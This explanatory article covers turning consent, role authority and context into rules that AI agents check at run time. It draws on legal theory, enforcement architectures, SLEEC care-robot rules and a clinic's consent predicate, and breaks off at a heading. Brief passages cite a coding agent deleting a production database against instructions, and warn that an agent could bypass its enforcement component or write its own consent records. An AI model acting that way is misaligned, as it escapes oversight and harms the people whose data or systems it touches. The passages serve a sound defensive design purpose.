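# Writing consent, role authority and context into rules that AI agents check

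## What is a rule that an AI agent can check?

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools such as e-mail, databases and payment services, with little or no human approval of each step. Today's agents are usually built on a large language model. They work in places that already have norms, which are standards of conduct set by a law, an institution or a social practice, usually in ordinary language. For example, a hospital has norms about who may see a record, and a company has norms about who may sign an order. People apply norms using judgement and a lot of background knowledge, but software needs rules. A rule is a norm, or part of one, written so that a program can decide whether an action complies. A policy is the set of rules that governs one agent or system, together with the way of combining them.

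A hypothetical clinic uses an AI agent to handle its correspondence. The clinic's norm is that the agent may send a patient's test results to another doctor if the patient has agreed, a clinician responsible for the patient has asked for it, and it serves the patient's treatment. A new secretary could follow that norm as written, but a program couldn't until somebody decided what data should represent "agreed" and "responsible". Part of what is missing is vocabulary, most of which lawyers and philosophers have already developed.

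### Obligation, permission, prohibition and power

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). *Rights* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates it with everyday cases. An obligation is a duty to act, such as an employer's duty to pay the wages in the contract. A permission is the absence of a duty to refrain. For example, anyone may pick up a shell on the beach because nobody has a duty to leave it there. A prohibition is a duty not to act, such as the duty to stay out of a neighbour's house.

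Duty, prohibition and permission can be defined in terms of one another, so a program that can handle negation and one of them can express the other two. Hochstenbach, Esteves and Verborgh, in *Automated Policy Negotiation*, write the link as D(A) = F(¬A) = ¬P(¬A). A duty to do A is a prohibition on not doing A, which is the lack of any permission not to do A.

Normative power is the ability to change what somebody may or must do, by an act such as ordering, consenting or appointing. It does not reduce to permissions, duties and prohibitions. When a ship's captain orders a midshipman to scrub the deck, the midshipman has a new duty. When the neighbour says "come in", the visitor is no longer forbidden to enter. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called rules about conduct primary and rules about changing them secondary. A full list of the primary rules would settle whether a person may,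 must or must not do each physical action, but only at the time of writing. The clinic cannot rely on a fixed list of whose results may go where, because patients change the rules daily by giving or withdrawing consent. The clinic's director also changes them by appointing a clinician whose requests the agent may then act on.

Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich observe in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* that computer systems generally treat permission to do something and the power to do it as the same thing, as in the database command that grants a user a "privilege". Outside computers, a person can have the power without the permission. Under canon law, a priest who leaves the priesthood keeps the sacramental powers but may no longer exercise them, so a sacrament he performs can take effect even though it is forbidden.

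van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, separate out a further notion, plain ability: what an actor can physically bring about, whatever the norms. An agent makes the difference matter. Suppose the clinic's agent has write access to the consent register. It has the ability to enter "patient agrees", and perhaps permission to do so when a patient has said so. It never has the patient's power to consent. If the system treats every successful entry as a valid consent, the agent can manufacture its own permissions.

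### How a signature becomes an authorisation

A computer stores plain data, such as a scanned signature, a time stamp, or a name beside a job title. Norms concern institutional facts such as consent and authority. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the philosopher John Searle gives the general form of the link between them as "X counts as Y in context C". For example, noises from a person's mouth count as an English sentence, some sentences count as promises, some promises count as legal contracts, and a certain sort of contract counts as getting married. Each step builds on the one before it, and the resulting status lasts only as long as people collectively accept it.

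Counts-as rules translate easily into code as if-then rules that derive one fact from another. In the clinic, a patient's signature on the release form might count as consent to share results. The formula needs its "in context C" because the same signature in the visitors' book authorises nothing. Counts-as rules can also extend one person's authority to another. Sileno and colleagues repeat a standard example from the logic literature, in which a secretary's signature counts as the employer's within the department.

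Searle later qualified the formula, noting that people sometimes confer a status without a rule. For example, a group gets used to making no decisions until Sally arrives, which in effect makes her the boss. This should worry anyone writing rules for AI agents, because a program that looks up job titles will not detect Sally's authority.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues take a division of labour from legal practice. Interpretation turns the text of a norm into formal rules. Qualification decides which of the norm's terms the facts of a case fall under, such as whether a scrawl is a signature or a locum is "responsible for" a patient. Assessment applies the rules to the facts so described. They automate assessment. Interpretation and qualification remain subjective, require legal expertise, and can be disputed in court. A counts-as rule settles some questions of qualification in advance, which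 can be an advantage or a drawback.

### The path of one action

Suppose a clinician asks the agent to send a patient's blood results to a cardiologist. The agent composes a call to its e-mail tool, with a recipient and an attachment. If the system has a run-time check, which tests a proposed action before it takes effect, an enforcement component holds the call and sends a description of it to a decision component. The decision component looks up the facts it needs, evaluates the policy and returns a decision, which the enforcement component carries out.

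Engineers call these the policy enforcement point and the policy decision point. Keeping them apart lets administrators change the policy without rewriting the application. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) standardises the messages between them so that neither depends on the other's inner workings. In older designs, the enforcement point stands between a user and a resource, such as a file. For agents, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places it on the tool call instead. The clinic's agent may be allowed to read the blood results, but the system must still check whether it should send this message to this recipient.

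The answer need not be yes or no. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running tool-using agents, defines the decision as a function

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

of the tool, the arguments of the call, the current state and the active policy. PROMPT means asking a person. A draft standard from OASIS, the body behind the access-control language XACML, has a different set of results: besides Permit and Deny there is NotApplicable, and there is Indeterminate. A missing consent record could well produce the last of these, and the clinic has to choose in advance whether its enforcement component then blocks the message or asks somebody.

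Facts can change while a request waits for approval. In the OpenID Foundation's draft approval procedure (2026), a refusal can come with an offer to request access. The enforcement component files the request and, once somebody approves it, asks the decision component for a new evaluation. Approval alone does not allow the action. If the patient withdrew consent while the request was pending, the second evaluation can detect this.

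Which facts should the decision component consult? Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that the agent's earlier steps belong among them. Reading a database is harmless and so is sending an e-mail, but an e-mail to an outsider straight after reading confidential records may be a leak. They define each policy (in the terms used above, each rule) as a function π(A, P, s\*, Σ) of the agent, its path so far, the proposed next action and a state shared across agents. The value is a probability of violation between 0 and 1. Several such values combine as

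v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…

so that scores of 0.1 and 0.2 give 0.28. The formula treats the violations as independent, which they often will not be. Little hangs on that in practice, since Kaptein and colleagues expect most real policies to be yes-or-no tests, and a single 1 makes the whole score 1. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its firmest requirement is that identical inputs always give identical outputs, so that an auditor can later reproduce any decision.

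### Rules in a prompt, rules from training

The clinic could instead type its norm into the agent's prompt, the text that instructs the model, as many organisations do. This makes a forbidden action less likely, but nothing blocks the action if the model proposes it anyway. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this practice "Pretty Please" policy enforcement. Her main example is a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. The established remedy would have been access control outside the model.

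Developers can instil norms at an earlier stage by training the model with examples and rewards until it tends to behave as they want. (In reinforcement learning, the trained model is called a "policy", which causes much confusion between research communities.) A trained tendency can apply in situations that no rule-writer listed. But like a prompt, it works by changing what the model is likely to propose, and it leaves no record of which condition an action met or failed.

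A run-time check has weaknesses too. It binds the agent only if every route to the outside world passes through the enforcement component, and Kaptein and colleagues concede that an agent able to write and run code might bypass that component and reach a tool directly. The check also needs a condition that a program can decide. Baracaldo accepts that for a norm such as "do not flatter the user", the best available methods are softer ones that steer the model without guaranteeing compliance. The clinic's norm looks more promising because at least part of it depends on records.

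### The clinic's rule, and two ways to get it wrong

Written for a decision component, the norm becomes:

```
permit send if consent_ok and authority_ok and context_ok
```

Each of the three names is a predicate, a condition that is true or false of the situation. The word "and" means that all three must hold, and if no rule permits a message, the enforcement component does not send it. The rule still leaves open what record makes consent_ok true, whose request satisfies authority_ok, and how a program could tell that a message serves treatment. Answering these questions is most of the difficulty.

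The simplest definition of consent_ok makes it true whenever a signed release form is on file. Suppose a patient signed a form last year so that results could go to a physiotherapist, and the agent now proposes to send new results to a dermatologist. The predicate is true, so the rule allows the message if the other two conditions hold, even though the norm forbids it. Suppose another patient told the clinician "yes, send it" during a consultation, but nobody printed a form. The rule blocks that message, although the norm allows it.

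The same definition has produced both errors, and tightening it to reduce one can worsen the other. Adding a condition with "and" can only shrink the set of messages that get through, so it blocks some wrongful messages and often some legitimate ones too. Dropping a condition does the reverse. Blocking everything would eliminate violations, but it would also stop useful work and would not be safe when a cardiologist is waiting for blood results. Wrongful messages are also harder to notice than blocked ones, because they look like any other line in the log, while someone may complain about a blocked message.

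Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) ran into both in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, which translated much of the 1981 act into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Their rules have the form "A if B₁ and B₂ and …", as does the clinic's rule. The act's opening clause makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if, at the time of birth, the father or mother is a British citizen or settled there. In the first draft, anyone's father or mother counted as a parent. But under a later section, a man counts as "father" only of his legitimate children, so the draft would have granted citizenship to some people whom the act excluded. Another section covers children born after a parent's death. A dead parent is not a citizen on the day of the birth, so the draft would have denied citizenship to some people whom the act included. The programmers found such gaps by reading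 on and revising, a method they described as trial and error.

Correct inference cannot expose errors of this kind. Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, points out that a formal system can guarantee that its conclusions follow from its rules and facts, but not that the formalisation was right or that all the relevant facts were included. Incorrect facts can also cause the same errors as a badly translated rule. If the clinic's rule is perfect but the register still shows a consent that the patient withdrew on Monday, the wrong message goes out, and rewriting the rule will not fix it.

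### From statutes to agents

In 1957, long before the nationality program, Layman Allen argued that logical form could expose ambiguities in a legal text and test its consequences before it came into force. Sergot's group built the first version of their program in the summer of 1983 and showed it the following January to Home Office officials who had worked on drafting the act. The program answered questions about individual cases, and where the act was vague it gave conditional answers, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." A human reader could then decide whether he met that condition, but a check on an agent's action has to produce a decision or refer the question to a person.

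Hochstenbach and colleagues trace three phases in the research that followed: it used logic programs, then languages designed for the Semantic Web (an effort to make web data machine-readable), and has lately returned to more traditional programming languages, including descendants of the logic programs. Dedicated languages for norms also appeared during this time, such as ODRL for the use of data and eFLINT for legal and contractual norms generally. Industry, meanwhile, needed to control who could open which file. XACML, which separates deciding whether to allow access from enforcing that decision, reached version 2.0 in 2005 and version 3.0 in 2013, according to LDAPWiki.

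Agents built on language models have brought these lines of work together, because an agent picks its own tools, recipients and wording as it goes, and these cannot be listed in advance in a fixed table of users and files. The Authorization API became a final standard in January 2026. In June the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced two working drafts for agents, one for the approval procedure and one for authorising calls made through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

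## How is a social norm turned into a rule?

Sergot's group could correct its nationality program by going back to the act, but engineers who want a robot to respect somebody's privacy have no single text to consult, and must first decide which parts of privacy the robot can respect. The most developed procedure for this deals with social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the first version, using the example of a robot that helps people dress. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) extends it from writing the rules to building and verifying the agent.

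In the 2022 version, people choose principles, connect them to what the robot can do, and draft simple rules. Then they look for concerns that each draft raises and conflicts between those concerns, and add exceptions. A new exception can raise a new concern, so they repeat this process until nobody objects to the rule. The 2026 version starts with the agent's capabilities and treats all of this drafting as a single stage. The next three stages are automated checks on the rule set, implementation, and verification of the agent's design against the rules. If the developers cannot complete a stage, even after going back to an earlier one, they are supposed to cancel the agent, which Calinescu and colleagues consider a good outcome.

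### From a principle to something a robot can detect

An agent's capabilities matter early because a rule can mention only what the agent can detect or do. They also affect which norms are relevant. Townsend and colleagues point out that a motion sensor that uses a camera has more implications for privacy than an infrared one, which may have few. Sometimes a norm requires a new capability. For example, a care robot that can tell when a patient is unwell should also have some way to fetch help.

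Townsend and colleagues start their list of principles with seven duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including fidelity, justice and the avoidance of harm. They add others from laws, professional codes, religious customs and consultation with users, and deliberately leave the list unranked. None of these principles can be programmed directly. "Dignity", for instance, might mean addressing a user as Professor or Rabbi, letting her make her own tea if she prefers, or helping her into religious dress.

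The two lists are linked by proxies, which are concrete stand-ins for principles and which an agent can act on. Consent or assent is a proxy for autonomy, as is the user's ability to give instructions. The proxies for privacy are keeping a half-dressed user out of sight and looking after personal data. The stakeholders (users, carers, lawyers, engineers and others) then match each proxy with capabilities. For example, they match assent with voice recognition, which lets the dressing robot hear a "yes".

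The clinic's release form is also a proxy, and a fairly distant one. The principle is the patient's control over personal information, the proxy is the patient's agreement, and the program reads an entry in a register. Part of the principle can be lost at each step. Townsend and colleagues accept this, and warn that rules about privacy may not capture everything that respect for privacy involves.

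The main worked example begins with a simple draft rule that the robot should open the curtains when the user tells it to. This serves the user's autonomy, but it could expose someone who is getting dressed. The stakeholders therefore add an exception for that case, in which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. They then add a second exception, so that the robot still opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

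### What the words in a rule mean

SLEEC rules use a small language designed for people who don't program. The basic form is:

```
when Trigger and condition
then Response within time
unless otherCondition then OtherResponse
```

The trigger and the responses are events, which happen at an instant and have names that start with a capital letter. The conditions use measures, which are values the agent can look up, such as whether the user is busy. The "unless" part is a defeater, which switches the rule off or replaces its result in stated circumstances.

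Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define the language over traces, which are time-stamped records of events and measures. If the trigger occurs at time T while the condition is true, "Response within t" requires at least one Response between T and T + t, and "not Response within t" forbids any in that interval. So a ban lasts only as long as its interval, and the program reads the conditions once, when the trigger occurs. Any behaviour that breaks no rule is acceptable, whereas the clinic's enforcement component blocks every message that no rule permits.

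"Unless" is easy to misread. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, compare the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". If Ana is in Rome, she might still attend remotely, so the sentence tells us nothing about that case. They therefore translate "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ: if ψ is false, φ must hold. By the same logic, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" doesn't forbid the robot to open them on an undressed user. It only removes the duty to open them. To get a prohibition, the writer has to supply a replacement, which gives

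(¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ)

where χ is what must happen when ψ is true, here keeping the curtains closed. A nurse or lawyer who wrote the short version would probably believe that it already protected the user.

Several exceptions in a row make a norm even harder to turn into a rule. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) gives priority to the last exception whose condition is true. In one of its rules, a rehabilitation robot shows a resting patient the next exercise, with three exceptions. It encourages the patient if they did too few repetitions, asks what is wrong if they have already had encouragement, and stops and alerts a nurse if they have a physical problem. The robot therefore alerts a nurse for a patient who is struggling and in pain. In Troquard and colleagues' formula for the curtain rule, a later exception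 counts only if the earlier one holds. Read that way, the robot would show the next exercise to a patient who completed every repetition and then felt pain. De Sanctis and colleagues do intend the pain exception to apply only after encouragement, and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary control program.

### A care robot, a fall and a fire

Calinescu and colleagues take one robot through all the stages. ALMI is a prototype that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Its developers chose two tasks with an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona: helping to cook a simple pasta dish, and calling for help after a fall or a fire. Three of its rules are:

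```
R1   when MealTime then InformUser within 10 min
     unless userOccupied then RemindLater

R2   when SmokeDetectorAlarm
     then CallEmergencySupport within 2 min

R3   when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 min
     unless (not humanAssents)
     then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 min
```

R1 tells the user about a meal, or postpones the reminder if the user is busy. R3 comes from the principle of autonomy, with assent as the proxy. If somebody falls and doesn't assent to a call, the robot must not make one for four minutes. (That is the rule as printed. The paper's prose speaks of three.)

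Suppose a woman falls at noon and tells the robot not to call anyone. R3 then bans the call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, R2 requires a call by 12:03, so the robot has to break one of the rules. If the alarm sounds at 12:03 instead, the robot can obey both rules by waiting until just after 12:04 to call, before R2's deadline of 12:05. A test for contradictions would not flag this second case, even though nobody would want the robot to wait while the kitchen burned.

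R3 has another fault, which occurs even when there is no fire. The measure humanAssents is false both when the woman says no and when she is unconscious and can't answer. Her silence therefore counts as a refusal, and the rule keeps the robot from calling. The ban lapses after four minutes, but no rule then requires the robot to call. Calinescu and colleagues classify the fault as over-restriction, because the rule stops the robot from doing something it exists to do.

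They repair both faults in one revision:

```
R3′  when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 min
     unless ((not humanAssents) and userResponsive)
     then not CallEmergencySupport within 1 min
```

The new measure, userResponsive, requires a new capability. The robot might ask "Are you okay?" and use its perception software to check for a response.

### Does the repair work?

If the robot correctly judges that the unconscious woman is unresponsive, the exception no longer applies to her, and the robot must call within four minutes.

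The shorter ban also deals with an alarm that follows the fall, because the ban ends at 12:01 and an alarm at noon or later gives the robot until at least 12:02 to call. Under Feng and colleagues' definitions, the rules can still conflict when the alarm comes first. If the alarm sounds at 11:58:30, the robot has until 12:00:30 to call. If it hasn't called when the woman falls at noon and refuses help, R3′ bans the call until 12:01, after R2's deadline has passed. A robot that calls as soon as it hears the alarm will never run into this conflict, but R2 allows it to wait.

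The repair does less for a person who refuses a call. The ban on calling ends at 12:01. Because the exception has replaced the duty to call, no rule then requires or forbids a call, and the robot may override her refusal a minute after she gave it. R3′ doesn't require the robot to ask her again first. The original R3 had the same weakness, but only from 12:04. The shorter ban lets the robot override a refusal sooner in every fall, including the great majority with no fire.

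The engineers could not have solved this by keeping the longer ban and adding a condition about smoke. In this language, as Feng and colleagues define it, the robot checks the conditions at the moment of the fall, so an alarm that starts a minute later would not count. Giving R2 priority over R3 would deal with the fire directly and leave refusals in force in homes where nothing is burning.

Checking the conditions only once, at the time of the fall, creates a further gap. If the woman refuses help and then loses consciousness thirty seconds later, the exception still applies because she was responsive when she fell. After the minute is up, the robot may call, but it has no duty to unless its sensors report a new fall.

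### From the rule to the running robot

At the implementation stage, developers use the rules to label training data and also turn them into guardrails, which check the robot's actions at run time. Calinescu and colleagues describe the guardrail for R3′ as preventing an emergency call after a fall "unless humanAssents holds", except when a higher-priority trigger, such as the smoke alarm, applies. The smoke exception is sensible and resolves the clash that remained in the rules. But the description omits userResponsive, so a programmer who followed it literally would block the call for the unconscious woman, bringing back the fault the team had just repaired. It also gives no time limit, so the block might never end.

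| At the moment of the fall | R3 | R3′ | Guardrail as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| She agrees to a call | Must call within 4 min | Must call within 4 min | May call |
| She refuses | No call for 4 min, then may call | No call for 1 min, then may call | No call |
| She is unconscious | No call for 4 min, then may call | Must call within 4 min | No call |

The paper's sentence shows how easily a condition can drop out when somebody restates a rule, even somebody who knows it well, though it doesn't establish what the robot's code does. De Sanctis and colleagues reduce this risk by writing the rules as a formal model, which a separate enforcement program runs alongside the robot. They tested it with nine rules, in simulation and on a real robot, and report a negligible delay. Someone still has to translate each rule into the model, but the program then enforces the model directly.

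The last stage, verification, could also catch a missing condition. Developers describe the robot's design in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and a program searches for behaviour that breaks a rule. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a robot designed to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The search found a case in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the robot took five minutes to call, although R3 allows four. A guardrail that blocked calls for unconscious people would break R3′ in much the same way, and the search could find this if the model included the guardrail.

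In the same case, the robot checks for assent just before it calls, five minutes after the fall. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, it would read humanAssents at the instant of the fall, before anyone could ask. Engineers need to decide which time the rule should use, because a person's answer can change in five minutes.

### What the automated checks look for

SLEEC-TK is one of two tools that check a rule set before anyone builds the robot. It translates the rules into a process algebra, a notation for systems that act and wait over time, and compares them in pairs to find conflicts and redundant rules. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti, 2025) applies this approach to a firefighting drone and a dressing robot.

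Feng and colleagues' tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the whole rule set into logic and uses a solver to search for a trace that satisfies it. In the table below, L(R) is the set of all traces that comply with a rule set R.

| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | No trace in L(R) ever triggers the rule | One rule has the robot open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it for 40 |
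| Situational conflict | In some reachable situation, triggering the rule makes a violation unavoidable | A refusal after a fall, then a smoke alarm |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule allows no new traces | Other rules already get the curtains open within 20 minutes, so a 30-minute limit adds nothing |
| Over-restriction | L(R) contains no trace that achieves a stated purpose | See below |
| Insufficiency | L(R) contains a trace in which a stated harm occurs | The robot complies with every rule and still exposes an undressed user |

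Rules that look harmless separately can cause over-restriction when combined. Suppose the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and must leave the user within 15 minutes of calling support. It then has to leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If its developers also want it to stay for at least half an hour, it cannot do so without breaking a rule. Comparing each rule separately with the purpose would not reveal this conflict.

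Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine rule sets, for systems that included care robots, a forest-protection agent and self-driving cars. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the 233 rules, 15 to 39 per set. They had already reviewed the rules by hand, but the tool still found 20 situational conflicts, 8 redundancies, 2 cases of over-restriction and 38 of insufficiency, and no vacuous conflicts. That makes 68 genuine faults, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The stakeholders dismissed six further insufficiency warnings as spurious. The tool analysed each rule set in less than a minute.

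The conflicts were easy for people to miss because each involved two or three rules and arose only under particular combinations of conditions. Still, the people who wrote the rules also helped write the paper, though they were separate from those who built the tool, and there was no comparison group. The method for finding situational conflicts also skips those in which no rule directly blocks another's response, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

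Finding a fault is only useful if the people who wrote the rules can understand it. Early users complained that the tool showed too many irrelevant measures with each conflict. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) removed these measures and tested the new version with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. All four resolved problems faster than with the old version. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the clearer explanations, because only four people took part and the new version also had an editor with autocomplete. For insufficiency, a short list of related rules helped, but a list of more than four was little better than reading the whole set.

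### What a consistency check cannot show

More than half of the faults that Feng and colleagues found were insufficiencies, which the tool can find only after somebody has described the harm. Even then, people may have to decide whether what was described is harmful. For example, the stakeholders debated whether it was bad for patients to be able to disconnect the sensors that tracked their health. The solver could show that the rules allowed this, but whether it was bad was an ethical question on which stakeholders may disagree.

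The tool depends on people in the same way when it checks for over-restriction, as the example of the unconscious woman shows. The robot originally had no measure of responsiveness, so nobody could have written the purpose "call for help if the person on the floor is unresponsive". Suppose the developers add userResponsive to the vocabulary, state that purpose, and run the check on the old R3. The rule passes because the solver finds a trace in which the woman is unresponsive and assents to the call. That is impossible, but the rules don't exclude it, so somebody has to add the constraint that unconscious people cannot assent.

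In 2024, Feng and colleagues reported no over-restriction in the 39 rules of their ALMI set, but that result covered only the purposes people had thought to state.

The checks also don't show whether a proxy is a good one. The solver treats humanAssents as a symbol that is either true or false. If engineers connected it to a sensor that detected whether the television was on, every check on the rule set would give the same result. The checks would also miss a more realistic mistake, such as speech software that interprets a groan as "no". Finding such a mistake takes tests with real people, or at least a conversation with someone who has looked after people who fall.

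A proxy that works in one place can fail in another. The clinic's agent should treat a patient's silence as a reason not to send the results, because a patient whom nobody has asked hasn't agreed to anything. R3 treated silence the same way and would have left an unconscious woman on the floor.

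## How can consent be written as a rule?

Consent is a normative power. When a patient agrees to let the clinic share her test results, she makes it permissible to do something that would otherwise wrong her. *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) compares this to magic because a person seems to create and remove other people's obligations simply by deciding to.

Consent removes one objection to an action but leaves any others in place. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of borrowing a car to get to the airport. The owner's consent releases the borrower from a duty not to take the car, but taking it could still be wrong if the trip hardly matters and the owner's family needs the car. The clinic's rule therefore combines consent_ok with two more conditions.

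### A state of mind or an act?

Philosophers disagree about what a person must do to consent. *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (Alexander, Hurd and Westen, 2016) defends the mental view, which holds that consent consists only of a certain state of mind. Hurd takes this to be an intention that the other person act, while Alexander takes it to be a decision to forgo any complaint if they do. On the mental view, a patient who decides at home that the cardiologist may have her results has already consented, and she is only reporting her consent when she tells the clinic.

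On the behavioural view, consent requires outward behaviour. Joseph Raz, quoted in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, defines it as any action or omission by a person who believes that it will change what somebody else may do, that it will do so because they act with this belief, and that observers will understand it that way. Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, holds that consent always requires public behaviour, and that this must be communication when the stakes are high. He considers failure to protest too ambiguous to count. Some philosophers require both a mental attitude and communication. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, argues that communicating consent is ordinarily enough, even if the person privately didn't mean it.

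Neither intuitions nor analogies have settled whether consent requires communication. Philosophers have reported opposite intuitions about the same cases. Dougherty compares consent to promising, which requires communication, while his opponents compare it to abandoning property, which they think does not. Renzo objects that each side has picked an analogy that already assumes its answer.

Renzo and Bolinger ask instead what consent is for. If its purpose is to give people control over their own rights, the mental view looks attractive. Renzo imagines a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car. The father cannot reach him, but decides to allow it so that his son will not become a thief. Renzo thinks the father has consented, though in a defective way that can leave the son with something to apologise for.

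Bolinger stresses that consent also protects the person who receives it. She imagines a world without consent, in which an operation is permissible only if the patient really wants it. A careful surgeon there might turn down even a sincere request, because patients can be mistaken about their own wishes. Consent solves this by moving the risk of such a mistake to the patient, but only if the surgeon can tell whether the patient has consented.

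An AI agent is in the surgeon's position, and the two views imply nearly the same rules for it. Defenders of the mental view agree that a person is to blame for acting without good reason to believe that someone has consented, so on both views the agent may not act on a wish that nobody has expressed. The views differ over mistakes. If a patient signs a clear release form while privately objecting to it, and the clinic sends her results, the clinic has wronged her on the mental view, though it is not to blame, while on Bolinger's view it has not wronged her. On Bolinger's view, she has to tell the clinic if she wants it to stop.

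The views also differ on what the clinic's register contains. On the mental view, every entry is evidence of a decision in somebody's head. On the behavioural view, the patient's signature can be the consent itself, but a line that a receptionist typed after seeing the signature is only evidence that the patient signed. On this view, a stored record can be the consent only if the patient creates it, for instance by ticking a box in the clinic's online portal.

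Evidence can be wrong, so an agent should not rely on the register alone if it records "yes" but the patient has written in an e-mail, "I never agreed to this". The clinic still needs the register because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires an organisation that relies on consent to be able to prove it (van Binsbergen, Steketee and colleagues, 2025, *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control*).

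Dougherty suggests that criminal law could define both mental and behavioural consent, and treat acting against a person's will as a worse offence than acting without an expressed yes. The same distinction would help a clinic review its errors. Sending a patient's results to a doctor she wanted to hide them from is worse than sending them to one she would gladly have told, even though consent_ok was false both times.

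### A definition of consent_ok

The clinic needs a grant from the right person that covers the message and is still in force:

```
consent_ok(message, now) if there is a grant g such that
    g.giver may decide for message.patient
    and g covers message.action, message.recipient
        and message.purpose
    and g.start <= now < g.end
    and nobody entitled to do so has refused or withdrawn
        consent to such a message since g
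```

The first line of the test rejects a consent form that a patient's husband signed for her without authority, but accepts one that a parent signed for a small child.

The second line concerns scope. Last year's form for the physiotherapist no longer lets the agent write to a dermatologist, because the recipient is different. A spoken "yes, send it" now counts if somebody enters it as a grant with a recipient and a purpose. The purpose matters even when the recipient stays the same, since a patient who lets a cardiologist use her results to treat her has not agreed to join the cardiologist's research study. The agent usually knows the purpose only from the request, so consent_ok checks the declared purpose, and context_ok checks whether the message really serves it.

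The last line includes refusals because a patient may sign a general release in March and then say in May that one doctor should get nothing. The words "since g" let her change her mind again, because a grant in June would come after the refusal.

### Six answers, of which five are "no"

If consent_ok returns only "false", the program must not send the message, but it can't determine from that value what to do next. The clinic therefore needs to store the reason.

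| State | What has happened | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | A grant covers the message and is in force | Go on to check authority_ok and context_ok |
| Refused | The patient said no | Hold the message and tell the clinician who requested it |
| Withdrawn | The patient said yes and later took it back | Hold the message, cancel others that rely on the same grant, and start the withdrawal procedure |
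| Expired | The period of the grant has ended | Hold the message and ask whether the patient wants to renew |
| Never asked | Nobody has put the question to the patient | Hold the message and arrange for somebody to ask |
| Unable to answer | The patient is unconscious or cannot understand the question | Hold the message and alert a clinician at once |

The rule for the care robot ALMI failed because it treated an unconscious woman's silence as a refusal. The clinic's agent holds the message whether a patient refuses or can't answer, so the same mistake is less obvious there, but it still matters because the clinician's next step differs. If the patient refused, the clinician should respect that. If she can't answer, the clinician should find out whether somebody else may decide for her, or whether the law allows the clinic to share the results without consent. The GDPR, for example, recognises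 protecting a person's vital interests as a legal basis separate from consent. If the clinic relies on that basis, it should record it instead of entering a consent that nobody gave.

The agent also shouldn't ask again after a refusal. Software can easily repeat a question, and a patient who gets the same one every Monday may eventually say yes just to stop the requests.

"Never asked" is the least reliable of the six, because the register can also show it when a patient has signed a form that staff haven't yet entered. *Implementing informed consent in federated medical research* (Hampf, Pley and colleagues, 2026) describes such delays in German university hospitals, where staff have to check paper forms and turn them into structured data. Before asking the patient, the agent could ask the front desk whether a form is waiting.

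### Capacity, understanding and pressure

A patient can say yes without giving valid consent. She may be too confused to decide, misunderstand the question, or feel that she has no choice. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, but a register mostly contains indirect evidence of the conversation in which she consented.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that consent requires only limited understanding. A person has to know that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. For the third, she and the person asking must share an understanding of what will change between them. A register can show that a nurse explained the release form for ten minutes in Turkish, but not that the patient and the nurse meant the same thing by "your doctors".

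Capacity is difficult to record because it varies with the decision and the time of day. A man with dementia may be able to decide in the morning who should see his blood results, but not that evening. A permanent field marked "has capacity" would be wrong about him that evening. Pressure is even harder to record because the person who applied it may also fill in the form. A daughter who wants her father's results might bring him in, answer for him, and hand over a signed release that looks like any other.

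Van Binsbergen and colleagues have encoded parts of the GDPR, including its rules on consent, in the norm language eFLINT. Their encoding has one predicate for whether people have been informed and another for whether the purpose is specific enough, and privacy experts enter both as judgements. It has no separate predicate for whether consent was freely given, so whoever records that a person has consented also vouches for that.

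The clinic can at least record who had the conversation, when, in what language, and who else was in the room. This record would help someone investigate a doubtful consent, though it would not prove that the consent was valid. It would also let the clinic write a cautious rule, such as requiring a clinician to recheck any release signed with a relative present.

### What withdrawal can undo

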